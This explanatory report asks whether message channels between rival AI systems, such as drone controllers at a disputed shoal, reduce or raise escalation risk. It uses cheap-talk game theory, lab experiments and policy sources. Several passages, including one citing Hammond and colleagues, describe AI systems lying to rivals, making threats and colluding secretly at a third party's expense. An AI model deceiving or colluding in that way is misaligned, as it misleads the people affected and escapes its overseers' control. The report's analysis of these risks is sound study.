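# Does communication between adversarial AI systems reduce or increase the risk of escalation?

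## What would rival AI systems say to each other, and what is escalation?

Adversarial AI systems act for, or advise, parties whose interests conflict, such as two militaries or two firms. They may share a channel, meaning any agreed way for two rivals to send each other messages. Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict, whether or not anyone intended it. Analysts disagree about how a channel affects the risk of escalation. Some expect channels to clear up misunderstandings before fighting starts, while others expect the systems to use them to lie, make threats or work together against a third party.

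Suppose two states, A and B, both claim a shoal and patrol it with armed drones, each directed by an AI system. A's drones leave their usual loop and turn towards B's. B's system has perhaps twenty seconds before they come within firing range. If it waits and the turn is an attack, B loses its patrol, but if it fires and the turn is harmless, B has started a fight over nothing. This case is invented, but *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), a Center for a New American Security study of uncrewed systems in the Indo-Pacific, lists accidents, miscalculation and inadvertent conflict among the risks, and points out that most militaries have little experience with such machines.

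Now suppose A's system can send one message. It could explain that the drones are going round a storm and will be back on their loop in ninety seconds. It could reassure B's system by promising to stay five kilometres away. It could threaten to fire unless B's patrol leaves. Or it could deceive B's system by sending the same storm story to cover an attack. B's system can't tell from the wording whether the story is true.

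### Who is talking to whom

At the shoal, the AI systems make the decisions, but they could instead advise an officer who decides. The advisory role is closer to current practice, judging by the examples in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey for the Cooperative AI Foundation of what can go wrong when many AI systems interact. Its examples include planning tools that the software company Palantir has built on language models, and the US Defense Department's evaluation of such models for military planning. An AI adviser can still shape an exchange between rivals by summarising the incoming message or drafting the reply, but a person decides whether to use a weapon and can take longer than twenty seconds to do so.

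People can also talk to each other about AI, which is what governments have so far agreed to do. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that Washington and Beijing agreed in September to hold talks on the subject. The official statements quoted in ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) add a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He was describing a line on which the two governments alert each other to serious incidents, not contact between the AI systems themselves. Much about the line is undecided. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese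 technology policy interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, said that the two sides would still have to agree how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other.

No government has publicly acknowledged letting its military AI systems exchange messages with a rival's. Much of the evidence therefore has to come from simulations and from analogies, such as hotlines between states and people bargaining in laboratories. More broadly, Horowitz (2026) holds in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that there is not yet enough evidence to assess empirically how AI affects stability between nuclear powers.

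*Algorithmic Stability* describes wargames that the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran in early 2023 with 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security. The players led a nuclear-armed state whose ally had a maritime dispute with another nuclear power. Some had an intelligence estimate of how far the rival had built AI into its security apparatus; the others did not. In the first round, each player chose three responses from a menu of 24, and there was no statistically significant difference between the two groups' choices. In their discussions, players worried that the rival's automated warning systems might be unable to tell a show of resolve from a deliberate escalation, and they counted on direct channels between people to make up for that. The group without the estimate put more effort into diplomatic contact.

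With only twenty-nine people in two groups, only a large difference would have shown up. More importantly, the researchers had scripted the rival's moves so that it escalated from round to round whatever the players did, and no message could have stopped it. The games are therefore decent evidence that experienced officials want a communication channel when they face an automated rival, but they can't show whether having one helps.

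### Three ways to escalate

*Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 RAND study for the US Air Force, counts a rise in a conflict's intensity or scope as escalation only if it crosses a threshold that at least one participant considers significant. These thresholds are subjective, and the two sides may have different ones. During NATO's 1995 air campaign against the Bosnian Serb Army, for example, planners used cruise missiles on an air-defence target for purely practical reasons, but Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders saw this as a major escalation.

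That was inadvertent escalation, in which one side does something on purpose that the other side considers escalatory but it does not. At the shoal, A's system might take a shortcut across water that B treats as a red line, with no reason to think this would provoke B. Escalation is deliberate when a side knowingly raises the stakes to gain an advantage, avoid defeat or send a signal. It is accidental when it results from a mistake, such as when a faulty sensor sends A's drones across the line against A's instructions.

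To prevent deliberate escalation, the RAND analysts recommend deterrence, which means convincing the opponent that escalating will do it more harm than good. To prevent inadvertent escalation, they recommend that each side learn where the other's thresholds lie and state its own. For accidents, they mainly recommend controlling one's own forces through training and clear rules of engagement. A communication channel seems most useful for preventing inadvertent escalation, but it can also help after an accident if A's system can report the fault before B's responds.

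The remedies overlap, though, because a statement of what one would regard as seriously escalatory also carries an implicit threat to retaliate. The RAND analysts count this as an advantage and cite the warning to Saddam Hussein against using chemical weapons in the first Gulf War, which both set a threshold and deterred him from crossing it. But a nervous recipient may notice only the threat. The analysts also observe that governments often do not know their own thresholds until the event happens, so they cannot communicate them in advance. An AI system that follows written rules could in principle do better because its threshold is already specified, but a system that has learned its behaviour from data may have no explicit threshold to send.

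The value of clearing up misreadings depends on how often they lead to war. In an October 2024 commentary, CNAS analysts called truly inadvertent wars rare and found few historical examples of conflicts that began without policymakers' authorisation, though they accept that provocative incidents can escalate a crisis. If leaders nearly always choose war knowingly, a channel that only corrects mistakes will prevent fewer wars than its advocates hope. But the historical record concerns people who had time to think, so it may be a poor guide to systems that have to respond within seconds.

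### Fear, temptation and threat

Two older ideas explain why a harmless turn can be dangerous. A situation has crisis stability if neither side gains by striking first out of fear that the other will. Horowitz adds that war is still possible under these conditions, but only as a deliberate choice. In a security dilemma, what one side does for its own safety makes the other less safe. If A arms its drones to protect them, B's drones are in more danger, and B's sensible reply endangers A's in turn. The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the standard account. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* summarises it as the argument that states with fundamentally compatible goals can still end up in competition and at war.

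The game theory tables below show how the motives differ. In each table, each side can either hold its fire or attack. The first number in a cell is A's payoff and the second is B's. The numbers are illustrative, and only their order and rough size matter.

The stag hunt takes its name from hunters who can bring down a stag together but are each tempted to settle for a hare alone:

| Stag hunt | B holds | B attacks |
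|---|---|---|
| A holds | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A attacks | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both sides prefer peace here, and each would attack only for fear that the other will. If both hold, neither gains by switching alone, and the same is true if both attack, so both outcomes are equilibria. Let p be A's estimate of the probability that B will hold. Holding then earns A an average of 4p, and attacking earns 3p + 2(1 − p), so A should hold if p is above two thirds. A message that B believes, and a reply that A believes, could raise each side's estimate that the other will hold above two thirds and leave both better off.

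The threshold is two thirds because A loses 2 points by holding when B attacks. If sturdier drones cut that loss to half a point, A should hold whenever p is above one third. This illustrates crisis stability, since a side that suffers less from being hit first needs less reassurance to hold.

In the prisoner's dilemma the motive is temptation:

| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
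| A holds | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A attacks | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Attacking earns A more whatever B does (4 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0). A promise to hold therefore changes nothing unless breaking it would leave the attacker worse off, for example because a commitment penalises attacking or because both sides expect many more patrols at the same shoal.

Chicken is named after the contest in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses:

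| Chicken | B holds | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A holds | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A attacks | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Mutual attack is now the worst result for both sides, and A should hold only if it thinks B is more likely than not to attack. Each side therefore gains by convincing its rival that it will attack regardless, because the rival will then hold. If both sides make this threat and carry it out, each gets a payoff of zero.

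So the same reassuring sentence calms a rival in the stag hunt and can embolden one in chicken. B's system also does not know which table applies, because A's payoffs are part of A's type, meaning its private characteristics, such as how much it would gain from attacking. *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) uses the prisoner's dilemma to list what makes cooperation likelier: small losses from being exploited, small gains from exploiting, large gains from cooperating, large losses from a breakdown, and each side's expectation that the other will cooperate. A message by itself could affect only the expectation. A formal theory addresses whether it can do so when it is cheap talk, meaning that the sender loses nothing by sending it, it binds no one, and it cannot be checked.

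Hammond and colleagues define conflict in similar terms. In mixed-motive settings, where the parties' interests partly overlap and partly clash, they call an outcome a conflict if some other outcome would have left one party better off and none worse off. On this definition, mutual attack is a conflict in all three tables. A successful surprise attack in the prisoner's dilemma is an escalation but not a conflict, because any change that helps the victim hurts the attacker. The two terms should therefore be kept distinct, since a lie that secured a quick victory could reduce conflict in their sense while making escalation worse.

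They argue that AI systems which serve their owners faithfully will also inherit their owners' conflicts, so delegating to these systems may make conflicts faster and larger. They are particularly worried about command and control, where systems that gather information, recommend actions or make decisions on their own could cause rapid unintended escalation if they are unreliable or more prone to conflict than people. They had some evidence for this from early simulations with language models, but they also accept that a sufficiently robust system could take in more information than a commander, consider more outcomes and report its own uncertainty more honestly.

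### What "more communication" can mean

The phrase covers three changes that people often treat as one. A and B may open a channel where they had none. They may send more messages over an existing channel, or send them faster. Or they may make the messages more believable, for example by letting B's system check the weather at the position A's system reports. Hotline studies mostly concern opening a channel, and their results may not hold for the other two changes. At the shoal, an open line is useless if the message takes thirty seconds to arrive, and a fast one helps little if B's system has no reason to trust the text.

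Horowitz, on the hopeful side, favours confidence-building measures, the arrangements rivals developed in the Cold War to avoid wars neither wanted. He proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, a forum in which states would share information about the AI-enabled systems they deploy, though he says such measures are no panacea. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis comes. More generally, the CSIS researchers object that warnings about AI and accidental war tend to overlook how more information reduces tension. However, all of them have communication between people in mind, and applying their arguments to two AI systems exchanging messages in seconds is an extrapolation.

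Those who worry that communication increases the risk can draw on Hammond and colleagues, who treat information as a strategic asset. A party that would gain from a false belief has a reason to create one, and its AI system may learn to do so. AI systems can also use communication for threats, extortion and collusion, which Hammond and colleagues describe as secretive cooperation at someone else's expense. They expect strategic incentives to increasingly limit honest exchange as the systems improve, because better technology removes the practical obstacles to communication but not the reasons to lie. Even an offer to talk can look hostile. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, told the Los Angeles Times (2026), for *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, that Chinese officials naturally regard any American proposal to limit a capability as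 a trap.

Among other remedies, Hammond and colleagues want researchers to develop ways for an AI system to reveal private information selectively and in a form the other side can verify. They do not conclude that rivals should keep silent.

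## How can messages that cost nothing prevent a conflict?

B's system can't check the storm story, and A's system loses nothing just by sending it, but that isn't enough reason for B's system to ignore it. As *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) explains, the listener acts on the message, and a mistaken action can hurt the speaker too. In the paper's example, a job applicant, Sally, knows her own ability, and an employer has one demanding job and one undemanding job. If Sally would be bored in a job below her ability and overwhelmed in one above it, she has no reason to lie, and the employer can believe her. If she wants the demanding job whatever her ability, perhaps because it pays better, she will always claim high ability, and the employer learns nothing.

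Farrell and Rabin call a message self-signalling when the speaker wants the listener to believe it if and only if it is true. The storm story is not self-signalling, because A's system would want B's system to relax whether the drones were harmless or about to attack.

### When interests partly overlap

Most rivals fall somewhere between Sally's two cases. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Sobel and Crawford, 1982) gives the standard model of this situation. One player knows a fact and sends a message about it, and the other then takes an action that affects both. In equilibrium, the sender reports only which of several ranges the truth lies in. The further the two sides' interests diverge, the vaguer the messages have to be, as Farrell and Rabin put it.

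Suppose A's drones near the shoal really are going round a storm and need up to 1 km of room, with every amount equally likely. Only A's system knows how much they need. B's system is willing to move its patrol back by exactly that amount, but A's system would like 0.1 km more. If B's system believed any exact figure it received, A's system would overstate the room needed by 0.1 km. B's system would learn to subtract 0.1 km, A's system would then add 0.2 km, and the figures would soon mean nothing.

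But suppose A's system says only "a little" or "a lot", and B's system takes these to mean less than 0.3 km and more than 0.3 km. B's patrol then moves back 0.15 km or 0.65 km, the averages of the two ranges. If A's drones need exactly 0.3 km, A's system would like 0.4, which is equally far from both responses. With any smaller need it prefers the response to "a little", and with any larger need the response to "a lot". It therefore tells the truth, because the only lie available is too big to be worth telling. If A's system wanted 0.25 km extra or more, even this crude message would stop working. (The calculation assumes that each side's loss grows with the square of the distance from its preferred response.)

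*Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) identifies incorrect statements in the original proof that such equilibria exist and gives a correct proof, so the theorem stands.

In this model, though, only one side has private information and only the other side acts, whereas at the shoal both sides have private motives and either can attack.

### Aumann's objection

The stag hunt in the previous section is closer to that situation, since each side would hold its fire if it were sure the other would. Suppose A's system promises to hold. If B's system believes the promise and holds, A earns 4 by keeping its word and 3 by breaking it. Farrell and Rabin call such a message self-committing because the speaker has a reason to carry it out once the listener believes it.

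The game theorist Robert Aumann argued in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990) that this was not enough, because a player in this kind of game wants the other to cooperate regardless of what it plans to do itself. If A's system plans to attack, A earns 3 if B holds and only 2 if B attacks. An attacker would therefore make the same promise as a peaceful system, so B's system learns nothing from it.

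In Aumann's example, two players get 9 each if both cooperate and 7 each if both play safe. If only one cooperates, that player gets 0 and the other gets 8. A player therefore needs to be at least seven-eighths sure that the other will cooperate before doing the same, and Aumann argues that a promise can't provide any of that confidence.

Farrell and Rabin take this argument seriously but suspect that talk would still do a good deal to help the players cooperate. They think people start from the usual meaning of words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe what was said. Equilibrium theory can't settle whether people behave this way, because every cheap-talk game also has a "babbling" equilibrium. In that equilibrium the listener ignores all messages, so the speaker might as well send noise, and the listener then has no reason to pay attention.

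### How fear alone can start a fight

Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, gave another reply to Aumann, one that does not assume people are honest or take words at face value. They began with a story from the economist Thomas Schelling. A householder with a gun goes downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar simply leave, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to.

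Their original model is about two countries deciding whether to build weapons. Baliga and Sjöström (2011), in *The Hobbesian Trap*, restate it as a choice between an aggressive action and a peaceful one, which here will be attacking and holding. Both sides choose at the same time, and only once:

| | B holds | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A holds | 0, 0 | −d, μ − B's cost |
| A attacks | μ − A's cost, −d | −A's cost, −B's cost |

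A side that attacks loses c, which stands for anything that makes it reluctant to attack, such as expense, domestic politics or conscience. Each side knows its own c, called its type, but not the other's. A side that attacks while the other holds also gains μ, the advantage of moving first. A side that holds while the other attacks loses d.

If c is below μ, a side does better by attacking no matter what the other side does, which makes it a committed aggressor. If c is between μ and d, the side wants to do whatever the other side does. If c is above d, the side would hold even if it knew an attack was coming.

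Suppose A thinks that B will attack with probability q. A expects (1 − q)μ − c from attacking and −qd from holding, so it should attack if its cost c is below μ + q(d − μ). Because d is larger than μ, this threshold rises with q. Each side is therefore more inclined to attack the more it expects the other to attack, which makes their actions strategic complements.

For example, suppose every cost between 0 and 1 is equally likely, μ is 0.01 and d is 1.2. Then only 1% of possible rivals are committed aggressors, and the other 99% would hold if they were sure the other side would. But A can't be sure, because there is at least a 1% chance that B will attack. A should therefore attack if its cost is below 0.01 + 0.01 × 1.19, or about 0.022. B can work this out, so it should expect an attack with a probability of at least 2.2%, which raises its own threshold to 0.036. A can work that out too,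 and its threshold rises to 0.053. By the seventeenth step the threshold has passed 1, and every type attacks.

This is the fear spiral. Baliga and Sjöström prove that without communication it leads to the game's only equilibrium, in which both sides attack with certainty. This holds however rare committed aggressors are, as long as there are some. The spiral occurs even though the players understand it perfectly, whereas Robert Jervis thought that spirals arise partly because the participants don't understand them.

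The result depends on some strong assumptions, including that every possible cost is below d, so nobody would hold if they expected an attack. If d were 0.8 in the example, a fifth of possible rivals would hold in any case, and the spiral would stop at a threshold of about 0.048. Both sides would then hold 91% of the time without communicating. In the general version of the model, the spiral continues until every type attacks if low-cost types are common enough, specifically if d times the probability of a cost below c is at least c for every c.

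The spiral also requires each side to be unsure of the other's cost. In the example, if only B's cost were known to everyone, and it was above 0.022, there would be an equilibrium in which B holds and A also holds unless it is a committed aggressor. However, B can't make its cost known just by announcing it, since it could announce a high cost whatever its true cost was.

### Why a peaceful rival might say "Hawk"

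Before they act, the two sides can now each send one free message at the same moment, either "Dove" (conciliatory) or "Hawk" (aggressive).

Baliga and Sjöström prove that the obvious plan, in which peaceful types say Dove and tougher ones say Hawk, can't work. A side that said Hawk would reveal that it was inclined to attack, and its rival would attack in self-defence. Tough types would therefore prefer to say Dove as well, as in Aumann's objection. Under any plan that divides the types at a single point, both sides are certain to attack.

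Their solution divides the types at two points. The very tough, with the lowest costs, say Dove. The fairly tough, who come next, say Hawk. The peaceable, with the highest costs, say Dove. The outcomes are as follows:

| | B very tough (says Dove) | B fairly tough (says Hawk) | B peaceable (says Dove) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A very tough (says Dove) | both attack | both attack | only A attacks |
| A fairly tough (says Hawk) | both attack | both hold | both attack |
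| A peaceable (says Dove) | only B attacks | both attack | both hold |

Surprisingly, peace holds when both sides say Hawk. In this equilibrium, committed aggressors always say Dove, so a side that says Hawk shows that it is not one of them. When both say Hawk, they know that each would hold back if the other did, so neither attacks. If one says Hawk and the other says Dove, each expects the other to attack, and because every type attacks when it expects an attack, both do.

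Fairly tough types say Hawk, even though Dove would make the rival more likely to hold, because saying Hawk lets them find out what the rival will do. Aumann was right that every type wants its rival to hold, but most types also want to know what the rival will do so that they can do the same. After two Doves, a side still doesn't know whether its rival is peaceable or very tough. After saying Hawk, it always knows what will happen, because the rival's reply settles it. A committed aggressor has no use for this knowledge, since it will attack anyway, and a peaceable side would have to fight far too often to get it.

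All types can want the same thing from their rival and still send different messages, because they differ in what they would give up for it. This is the gap in Aumann's argument. It also explains why the two extremes send one message and the middle types send another, instead of the types dividing into simple ranges as in Sobel and Crawford. Baliga and Sjöström note that the wish to coordinate arises only because both sides can talk and act.

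### The example with numbers

Let x be the cost that separates the very tough from the fairly tough, and y the cost that separates the fairly tough from the peaceable. Because costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, x is also the share of rivals who are very tough, and y − x is the share who are fairly tough.

A side with cost c has three sensible plans:

- If it says Hawk, it avoids fighting only when the rival says Hawk too, so it expects −(1 − (y − x))c.
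- If it says Dove and holds when the rival also says Dove, it fights the fairly tough and is attacked by the very tough. It expects −(y − x)c − 1.2x.
- If it says Dove and attacks in any case, it always pays c but gains μ against the peaceable. It expects −c + (1 − y)μ.

A side whose cost is exactly y must be indifferent between the first two plans, and a side whose cost is exactly x between the first and the third. This gives the two cutoff equations in *The Hobbesian Trap*, here with costs spread evenly and d at 1.2:

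(1 − 2(y − x))y = 1.2x

(y − x)x = (1 − y)μ

When μ is 0.01, the solution is x ≈ 0.153 and y ≈ 0.205. In the first equation, 0.896 × 0.205 and 1.2 × 0.153 both equal about 0.184. In the second, 0.052 × 0.153 and 0.795 × 0.01 both equal about 0.008.

15.3% of rivals are very tough, 5.2% are fairly tough and 79.5% are peaceable. Both sides hold if both are peaceable (0.795 squared, or 63.2%) or both are fairly tough (0.3%), for a total of about 63%. In about 24% of cases (2 × 0.153 × 0.795), one side attacks while the other holds. In the remaining 12%, both attack. Without messages, both would have attacked every time.

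Three sample types show that nobody would gain by switching to another type's plan:

| Cost of attacking | Say Hawk | Say Dove, hold after two Doves | Say Dove, attack in any case | No channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (very tough) | −0.047 | −0.186 | **−0.042** | −0.050 |
| 0.18 (fairly tough) | **−0.171** | −0.193 | −0.172 | −0.180 |
| 0.60 (peaceable) | −0.569 | **−0.215** | −0.592 | −0.600 |

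The best plan for each type is in bold, and it is always better than having no channel. Baliga and Sjöström show that this is true of every type, so both sides would agree to open a channel even though each knows the other may use it to lie.

Two Dove messages stop the spiral in this example. Suppose everyone with a cost below 0.205 were going to attack. Without the messages, the threshold for attacking would be 0.01 + 1.19 × 0.205, or 0.254, so some sides with higher costs would join in and the spiral would continue. When a rival says Dove, the listener learns only that it isn't one of the fairly tough types in the middle, but this lowers the chance that it will attack to 0.153 divided by 0.948, or 16%. The threshold is then 0.202, just below the cost of the least peaceable of the peaceable types, so nobody else has a reason to join in.

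### The price of talking

In the example, one-sided attacks happen only when the two sides can exchange messages. Without messages, both sides always attacked, so neither was attacked while holding. With messages, a peaceable side says Dove, hears Dove, holds, and is attacked about 15% of the time, and each time it loses 1.2, more than it would lose in a mutual fight. Baliga and Sjöström prove that such attacks occur in every cheap-talk equilibrium that sometimes keeps the peace. Preventing them would require committed aggressors to identify themselves, which they have no reason to do.

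Whether a state should open a channel therefore depends on what it most wants to avoid. In this example, the channel cuts the risk of a fight of any kind from 100% to 37%, but it creates a risk of being caught off guard that did not exist before. Peaceable states accept that risk because the alternative is certain war. They might not if the alternative were milder, as it would be with d at 0.8.

Only 1% of rivals are committed aggressors, but 15% say Dove and then attack. The other liars would hold if they were sure their rival would too. They attack to protect themselves in case the rival is also lying, and because they lose little by fighting. So when a system says Dove and then attacks, that is weak evidence that its owner wanted a war.

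The table below solves the same two equations for other values of μ, which in this example is also the share of committed aggressors:

| μ | Both hold | One side attacks | Both attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 85% | 12% | 3% |
| 0.01 | 63% | 24% | 12% |
| 0.05 | 43% | 27% | 30% |
| 0.08 | 39% | 19% | 42% |

Baliga and Sjöström's main theorem is that the chance of peace approaches 100% as μ, the share of committed aggressors, approaches zero. In this example, the equations have no solution when μ is above about 0.082, so this equilibrium disappears. Too many of the rivals who say "Dove" are then dangerous for peaceable sides to trust the message. The 8% threshold isn't an estimate for real states, but it shows that committed aggressors can make talk useless even when they are far from a majority.

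Even with a small μ, the good outcome isn't guaranteed, because the babbling equilibrium still exists and so does a second informative one. With μ at 0.01, the second informative equilibrium has cutoffs of about 0.010 and 0.498, so nearly half of all types say Hawk. Both sides hold only 49% of the time and both attack 50% of the time, though one-sided attacks fall to 1%. The model doesn't determine which equilibrium the players will reach. They have to share an understanding that two Hawks mean peace and that a Hawk and a Dove mean war, which is not how people would normally read the words. Farrell and Rabin warn against equilibria that depend on odd readings of plain language, and their warning seems to apply here. In the table of sample types, the fairly tough side also gains barely 0.001 by saying Hawk instead of lying, so a small error in its estimate of its rivals could lead it to lie.

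Baliga and Sjöström offer historical cases for their three kinds of player. Britain was a sincere dove before the First World War, when Churchill proposed a "naval holiday" for 1913 and the Germans took a hawkish line, which set off an arms race. Hitler was an insincere dove in 1935, when he signed a naval accord he did not intend to keep, which limited the German fleet to 35% of the British one. Ronald Reagan was a hawk who called the Soviet Union an evil empire and later made arms control agreements with it. These cases illustrate the types but don't test the model, because Baliga and Sjöström chose them knowing how each had turned out.

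### When the model does not apply

Baliga and Sjöström say that their results on communication are irrelevant to the outbreak of war if the advantage of striking first is large. A side that wants to attack even a peaceful rival needs to be deterred, because reassurance won't stop it. In the model, a larger first-strike advantage (μ) increases the number of these committed aggressors and makes everyone else more tempted to attack.

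July 1914 illustrates the problem. In Baliga and Sjöström's account, which draws on Henry Kissinger, Germany's war plan required defeating France within six weeks, before Russia could fully mobilise. When Russia mobilised, it assured Germany that the move was not directed against it. Germany attacked France anyway. The assurance may have been sincere, but waiting to find out would have ruined the plan. The two patrols at the shoal could be in the same position if whichever fires first destroys the other. A channel between their systems would then do little good.

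Baliga and Sjöström also write that cheap talk can't solve the problem of false alarms, which was the subject of Schelling's formal model. In that model, the warning system is imperfect, and each side may attack because it wrongly believes that an attack has begun. Cheap talk can reveal something about what a rival wants, but a system that trusts its rival's motives may still have a faulty sensor. A's system may therefore be unable to prevent a fight just by reporting a fault in its drones. The report would help only if B's system had some reason to think that an attacker would not send it, and a costly signal might provide one.

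Talking helps less under other assumptions. In the model in *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma* (Acharya and Ramsay, 2013), even minor misperceptions can prevent cooperation between states, and in many situations letting the states talk before they act does not restore it. The model includes higher-order uncertainty, meaning a state's doubt about what the other side believes about that state's own beliefs. The two models show that messages that cost nothing can stop a spiral of fear, but not that they usually will. Neither model includes other parties who might send messages, such as a third party that wants the two sides to fight.

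### What people do in the laboratory

Experiments with people can at least test Aumann's claim that a promise to cooperate changes nothing. *Communication in Coordination Games* (Cooper, DeJong and colleagues, 1992) compared no messages, messages from one player, and simultaneous messages from both. In one game, a safe choice paid 800 whatever the other player did, and a cooperative choice paid 1,000 if both players made it and nothing otherwise. In the last 11 of 22 rounds, both players cooperated 0% of the time without messages, 53% with one-way messages and 90% with two-way messages, according to *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000).

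In a different type of game, Cooper and colleagues found that one-way messages increased cooperation, but two-way messages did not always reduce failures to coordinate.

Their first game also avoids Aumann's objection, because a player who chooses the safe 800 gets it whatever the other does and so has no motive to send a false promise. Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, added that motive by making the safe choice pay 900 if the other player cooperated and 700 if not. When both players could send messages, 81% of announcements were promises to cooperate, but players cooperated only 42% of the time. When both had promised, they followed through in only half of cases, compared with 96% when the same researchers repeated Cooper and colleagues' game. They concluded that agreements are fragile when each player cares what the other does, as Aumann had argued.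 The promises still had some effect, since players who could not send messages cooperated only 19% of the time.

Charness found a much larger effect. He recruited 252 people in Barcelona, nearly all of them students, and paid them about $10 each on average. They played ten rounds with changing, anonymous partners. In each pair, one player marked a slip of paper to say which option he or she intended to choose, and the other read it before choosing. In one version of the game, both players got 90 if both cooperated and 70 if both played safe, and if only one cooperated that player got 10 and the other got 80. This gives the sender the motive to mislead that Aumann described. Charness also ran the game without messages, with the sender choosing before writing the message, and with the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma:

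| Version | Senders who announced cooperation | Both players cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt, no message | – | 16% |
| Stag hunt, message and then choice | 95% | 86% |
| Stag hunt, choice and then message | 82% | 38% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, message and then choice | 79% | 2% |

In the prisoner's dilemma, most senders promised to cooperate and then didn't, and most receivers expected them to break the promise. This rules out the simplest explanation for why messages work, that people feel bound by what they have written. The same kind of written message worked in the stag hunt because a sender who expected the receiver to believe it did best by keeping the promise.

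It isn't clear why Clark, Kay and Sefton found so much less cooperation. Charness tried their payoffs with his own one-way written messages, and both players cooperated 84% of the time, so the payoffs were not the reason. He suggests that two simultaneous messages may be harder to interpret, that paper may be more convincing than a computer screen, or that the two groups of participants had different expectations of each other. The first two possibilities are a concern for AI systems, whose messages would be electronic and would probably go both ways.

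None of these experiments tests Baliga and Sjöström's equilibrium. All the players knew each other's payoffs, and the stag hunts had no hidden players who would attack regardless, so nobody had to wonder whether a friendly message came from one. The experiments show that promises can work between people who would both rather cooperate and know this about each other. A crisis between two armed states is harder because each side doubts that the other would rather cooperate.

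The version in which senders chose their action before sending a message may be the most relevant to the shoal, because A's drones have already turned by the time B's system receives the storm story. The economist Joseph Farrell suggested in 1988 that Aumann's argument would be much stronger in this version, since a promise can no longer influence what the sender does. Charness's results mostly support this, though he had only six groups of six players. Two groups cooperated almost throughout, two soon stopped almost entirely, and two were still divided after ten rounds. In his most cautious statistical test, the results did not differ significantly from those without messages. If A's drones are on their way to attack, the message can't change that decision, so B's system has less reason to believe it than if A's system had announced the detour before the drones left their loop.

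## How can talking make a conflict more likely?

In the models in the previous section, only the two rivals can speak, neither can arm in anticipation of talks, and nobody records what they say. If any of these conditions changes, a communication channel can lead to fights that would not have happened without it. Rivals can also use the channel to make threats, which they have no reason to do in the stag hunt but have a lot to gain from in chicken.

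### A third party who wants a fight

Suppose a hardline faction in A's navy knows how A's system is set and wants it to attack. The faction controls no drones and can only make a public statement, which B's system will also pick up. Baliga and Sjöström show in *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* that such a statement can start a fight, even if everyone knows what the faction wants.

They add a provocateur to the game behind the fear spiral. The provocateur knows A's cost of attacking but not B's, and wants A to attack and B to hold. If A is going to attack or hold regardless, a provocation would only make B more aggressive, so the provocateur stays silent. Provoking A helps only if A would attack when it expects B to attack and hold otherwise.

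B can work this out, so when it hears a provocation, it concludes that A was wavering and will now attack. B then attacks too, unless the downsides of attacking are so large that it would hold back even if A attacked. A learns nothing about itself from the provocation, but it knows how B will react, so it attacks in self-defence.

In the earlier example, with μ at 0.01 and d at 0.8, each side attacks only if its cost is below 0.048 when there is no provocateur. When there is one, it sends a provocation whenever A's cost is between 0.305 and 0.642, under the model's equations. After a provocation, A always attacks and B attacks 80% of the time.

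| | No provocateur | Provocateur in A |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold | 91% | 22% |
| One side attacks | 9% | 39% |
| Both attack | under 1% | 38% |

Much of the damage happens when the provocateur says nothing. B infers from the silence that A isn't wavering, so A's cost must be either below 0.305, in which case A will attack, or above 0.642, in which case it will hold. The chance that A attacks is then 46%, compared with 5% if there were no provocateur. B therefore attacks if its own cost is below 0.373, which in turn leads A to attack at any cost below 0.305. Baliga and Sjöström compare this to the Sherlock Holmes story in which the clue is that a dog didn't bark.

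They prove that the provocateur's presence makes every type of A and B worse off, including the most aggressive types, because they too would rather face a rival that holds. The provocateur itself gains only if A attacks when it would otherwise have held. If A was always going to attack, the provocateur would prefer B to ignore its silence, but it can't make B do so.

Provocations differ from direct talks in which types the messages single out. In direct talks, the messages single out the fairly tough types, and those who remain are peaceful enough to trust. A provocation singles out waverers who would mostly have held back, so those who remain are more dangerous on average.

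### When provocation fails

The argument holds only if each side is more inclined to attack when it expects the other to attack (strategic complements). In a game like chicken, a side that expects an attack backs down. A statement that made B more aggressive would therefore make A back down. The provocateur wants the opposite, so it would never make such a statement.

In that case, Baliga and Sjöström find that a pacifist has influence instead. A pacifist who wants A to hold back whatever the consequences can stage a peace rally when A is inclined to attack but could be frightened out of it. B takes the rally as a sign that A will back down, so B becomes more aggressive, and A does back down. Their example is the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, which proposed that Britain give up its nuclear weapons unilaterally. The rally leaves A worse off and B better off, and it could make peace more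 or less likely. Provocation still works if there is a small chance that B will back down, but not if that chance is large.

There is always an equilibrium in which A and B both ignore the provocateur, and in the example it would restore the 91% chance of peace. But a side that ignores a provocation while its rival reacts to it will be attacked while holding. An appeal for calm doesn't solve this, because a committed aggressor would make the same appeal. Domestic politics can also eliminate the peaceful equilibrium, if B's leader gains enough popularity from hitting back.

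A private channel between A and B might help them ignore the provocateur together. However, Baliga and Sjöström write in *The Hobbesian Trap* that nobody knows to what extent two rivals can defeat a provocation by messaging each other.

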